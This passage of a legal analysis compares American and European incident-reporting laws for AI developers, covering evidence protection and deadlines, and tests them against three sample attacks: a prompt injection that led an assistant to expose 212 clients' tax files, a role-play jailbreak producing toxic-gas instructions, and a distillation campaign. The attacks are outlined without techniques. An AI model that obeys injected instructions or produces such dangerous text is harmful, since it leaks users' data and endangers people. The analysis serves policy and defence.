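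Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and contain the same four items as in California. The state's general public-records law protects trade secrets and some other commercial information, and a developer can ask for that protection when it files.

The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the state attorney general enforces the Act and that it gives individuals no right to sue. An individual therefore cannot sue a developer merely for reporting late, but the Act does not prevent someone with a separate negligence claim from asking for the report. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, point out that a company can state in its report what it controlled and what third parties controlled. That may help the company explain itself to a jury, but it protects the company much less than a rule keeping the report out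 of court would.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The federal government has tried to limit such laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order from late 2025 that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so developers still have to comply unless a court blocks the laws or Congress overrides them. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

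New York can also let developers meet a federal reporting standard instead of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California can do the same, but only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and is meant to address catastrophic risk. A general law on cyber incidents would probably not qualify.

### The federal law of 2022

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 after years of relying on companies to report voluntarily. The Act requires a covered company to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it (U.S. Code, *Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2022).

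Companies do not have to report incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) until CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to issue that rule. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the draft is not public, so nobody outside government knows how much CISA has changed its 2024 proposal.

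That proposal covered most companies above small-business size in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, so a large AI developer would probably have had to report. Federal News Network expected the rule to reach tens of thousands of organizations (*CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules*, 2026), although some lawmakers and industry groups want it narrower.

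The statute requires a company to report an incident only if it involves a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on operational safety, a disruption of business, or unauthorised access through a compromised supplier such as a cloud provider. It does not require reports of attacks that nearly succeeded or of red-team findings.

In return, the 2022 Act gives a report more protection in court than the other reporting laws discussed here do. Under the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, no federal or state court or regulator may receive the report in evidence, and it is not subject to discovery. The same applies to drafts, emails and other records the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing it. The report is also exempt from public-records laws, and submitting it does not waive privilege and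 cannot itself be the basis of a lawsuit.

The protection does not cover anything else, so the accounting firm's clients could still obtain the assistant's logs and the engineer's memo, neither of which was written for CISA. If the developer sends the same document to CISA and five competitors, a client can argue that reporting to CISA was not its "sole" purpose and that it is therefore unprotected. The developer should write the CISA report separately and assume that plaintiffs will be able to obtain the competitors' version.

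The 2022 Act also lacks the 2015 Act's override of privacy law. It expressly does not permit disclosures that the Stored Communications Act forbids, so a developer that wants to include a user's messages in a report must rely on that law's consent exception, another of its exceptions, or the 2015 Act.

Regulators may not use information they obtained solely through a report to CISA to take action against the company, unless they let companies satisfy their own reporting rules by filing with CISA. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies have asked for this alignment because it would save them from filing several reports, but each regulator that accepts the CISA report could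 also use it against them.

A company that stays silent loses more of this protection. CISA can first ask for information, and the company's answer has the same protection as a report. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and it may give what it learns to prosecutors and regulators to use against the company.

The 2022 Act extends the same protections to cyber incidents that a company reports voluntarily. The clause that delays the duty to report until the final rule does not mention voluntary reports. On a literal reading, the developer could report the theft of the tax files to CISA today and keep that report out of the clients' lawsuit. This protection would fill one of the largest gaps in the 2015 Act, and it would not expire.

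No court appears to have tested this reading. CISA does not advertise it either, and Mascellino's account of the agency's new reporting form mentions only the older programme for critical infrastructure information. A developer that relies on this reading should say in its report that it is filing under section 681c of title 6, which covers voluntary reporting. The toxic-gas jailbreak probably would not qualify, because it put no system or data at risk.

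### Three European laws

**The AI Act** requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

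A single death can therefore trigger the European duty to report, while California's second category requires a risk to more than 50 people. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets a deadline of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Officials must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information, but the AI Act does not bar anyone from using a report in court.

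The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. They left in place the separate duty for providers of general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** is the European law most likely to cover a prompt injection. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report any vulnerability that an attacker is actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a product's security. They must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

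The Act covers products, not online services on their own. An assistant that customers install on a laptop or phone is a product, and the servers the app needs to work count as part of that product. A chatbot that people reach only through a web browser is probably outside the Act.

The 24-hour deadline can pass long before a fix is ready. In the sample case, the developer needed nine days. National teams normally pass notifications to their counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but they can delay this for cybersecurity reasons. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and authorities may inform the public about a severe incident if that would help prevent or limit it.

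**The NIS2 Directive** applies to medium-sized and large organizations in listed sectors, including energy, health, banking and cloud computing. They must report significant incidents to a national authority or response team, with a first warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. AI development is not a listed sector, but a developer that rents out access to its models may count as a cloud provider. For cloud providers, an incident can be significant if it causes a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or exposes the company's trade secrets. Authorities can inform the public after consulting the company.

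NIS2 also provides that the "mere act of notification" shall not subject the company to increased liability, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar clause. This prevents a claimant from arguing that the company is liable because it reported. It does not require a court to ignore the report's contents, so if the developer admits in its notification that it knew about the weakness for two months, that time can still count against it.

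German data-protection law gives stronger protection to companies that report breaches of personal data. Authorities cannot use a company's notification to prosecute or fine it unless the company consents.

The difference between these clauses and the American bar on evidence may soon matter more in Europe. For products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the EU's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. An American court could also order the developer to produce its European reports, since the Supreme Court held in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) that foreign secrecy rules do not automatically prevent such orders.

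| Law | Can the public see the report? | Can a plaintiff obtain it? | Does it limit regulators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, only an anonymised summary | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act | Not its trade secrets | Probably | No |
| 2022 Act | No, but CISA may share anonymised findings | No, but underlying records remain available | Yes, with exceptions |
| AI Act | Not its confidential parts | Possibly | No |
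| Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 | Authorities may inform the public | Possibly, but reporting alone cannot increase liability | No |

### The three sample reports

Most of these laws would not require the developer to report any of the three attacks. The table assumes that the developer is large enough for each law to apply, and that the final rule under the 2022 Act resembles the proposal.

| Law | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Distillation |
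|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| 2022 Act, once in force | Possibly | No | Probably not |
| AI Act | Probably not | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if the assistant is an installed product sold in the EU | Probably not | Probably not |
| NIS2 | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly |

The prompt injection exposed 212 people's files but did not harm anyone's health. Under the 2022 Act, the developer would have to decide whether that was a "substantial" loss of confidentiality. Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act does not depend on how many people lost data. Because an attacker exploited a flaw in the assistant, the developer probably has to report the flaw if it sells the same app in Europe, even though the victim was in Ohio.

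Older breach-notification laws are at least as important. Every American state requires companies to tell residents when someone steals sensitive data such as Social Security numbers, which tax files contain. Ohio generally allows 45 days. The developer would have to notify the accounting firm, which would have to notify its clients. A federal rule also requires tax preparers to tell the Federal Trade Commission about breaches that affect at least 500 consumers. The theft of 212 files falls below that threshold, though a file may contain several people's data.

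The jailbreak produced dangerous text but injured no one. California would not require a report even if thousands of users repeated it, unless serious harm followed. If one person died, a developer of a model with systemic risk would probably have to tell the EU's AI Office, but by then the competitor's model would have been exposed for as long as it took someone to make the gas.

Nobody was hurt in the **distillation** campaign either, and the operators copied the model's answers, not its weights. NIS2 might apply if they obtained a trade secret, such as the model's hidden reasoning, or caused a large enough direct loss. Five million ordinary answers are probably not a trade secret, and lost future sales are hard to classify as a direct loss.

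### Does compulsion weaken voluntary sharing?

Opponents of broad reporting duties fear that companies would do only the minimum required. They also fear that the engineers who understand an attack would spend its first three days filling out forms, and that lawyers would check every message to other companies for inconsistencies with the official account. Companies that commented on CISA's proposal warned that it would flood the agency with low-impact reports and collect sensitive information from victims, according to Wiley Rein's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

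Supporters answer that a duty to report protects companies. Executives cannot be blamed for choosing to report an attack when the law requires it, and a company that reports does not look worse than its rivals, because they must report attacks too. Voluntary reporting had also left the government with limited information about attacks. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the 2022 Act to concerns after the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline.

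The SolarWinds campaign can support the case for either voluntary or mandatory reporting. It was exposed voluntarily. The security firm FireEye discovered it in 2020 while investigating its own breach, and told the public and other companies though no general federal law required it to. But by then the hackers had been inside other organizations' networks for months, and the government learned of the campaign only because one victim was skilled enough to notice it and willing to disclose it.

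Evidence from securities law suggests that a duty to disclose can encourage companies to say more than the law requires. Since December 2023, American public companies have had to disclose material cyber incidents to investors within four business days of deciding they are material. Several companies used the new disclosure heading for incidents they had not found to be material, and in May 2024 a senior Securities and Exchange Commission official asked companies to use a different heading for voluntary disclosures. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2006) found that companies wrote more about information security in their annual reports after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened rules on financial reporting, although the Act did not require them to discuss it.

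These are statements to investors, and they rarely contain anything an engineer could use to block an attack. They show that companies required to report don't necessarily stop speaking publicly. But they reveal little about what security teams tell each other in private, which is where the opponents expect the damage.

The dispute over attacks on AI models is mostly about future laws, because sharing data on nearly all jailbreaks and distillation is voluntary under current ones. If California lowered its threshold to include every serious jailbreak, the opponents' concern would become more pressing, since SB 53 gives developers no protection in court for what they report. A lower threshold would be easier to defend if the state copied the 2022 Act's bar on using reports as evidence and left plaintiffs free to obtain the underlying logs. Requiring the state to send useful warnings back to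 developers would also help. The 2022 Act requires CISA to do this quickly and without naming the victim, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual summary, which would reach a competitor long after a role-play jailbreak had spread.
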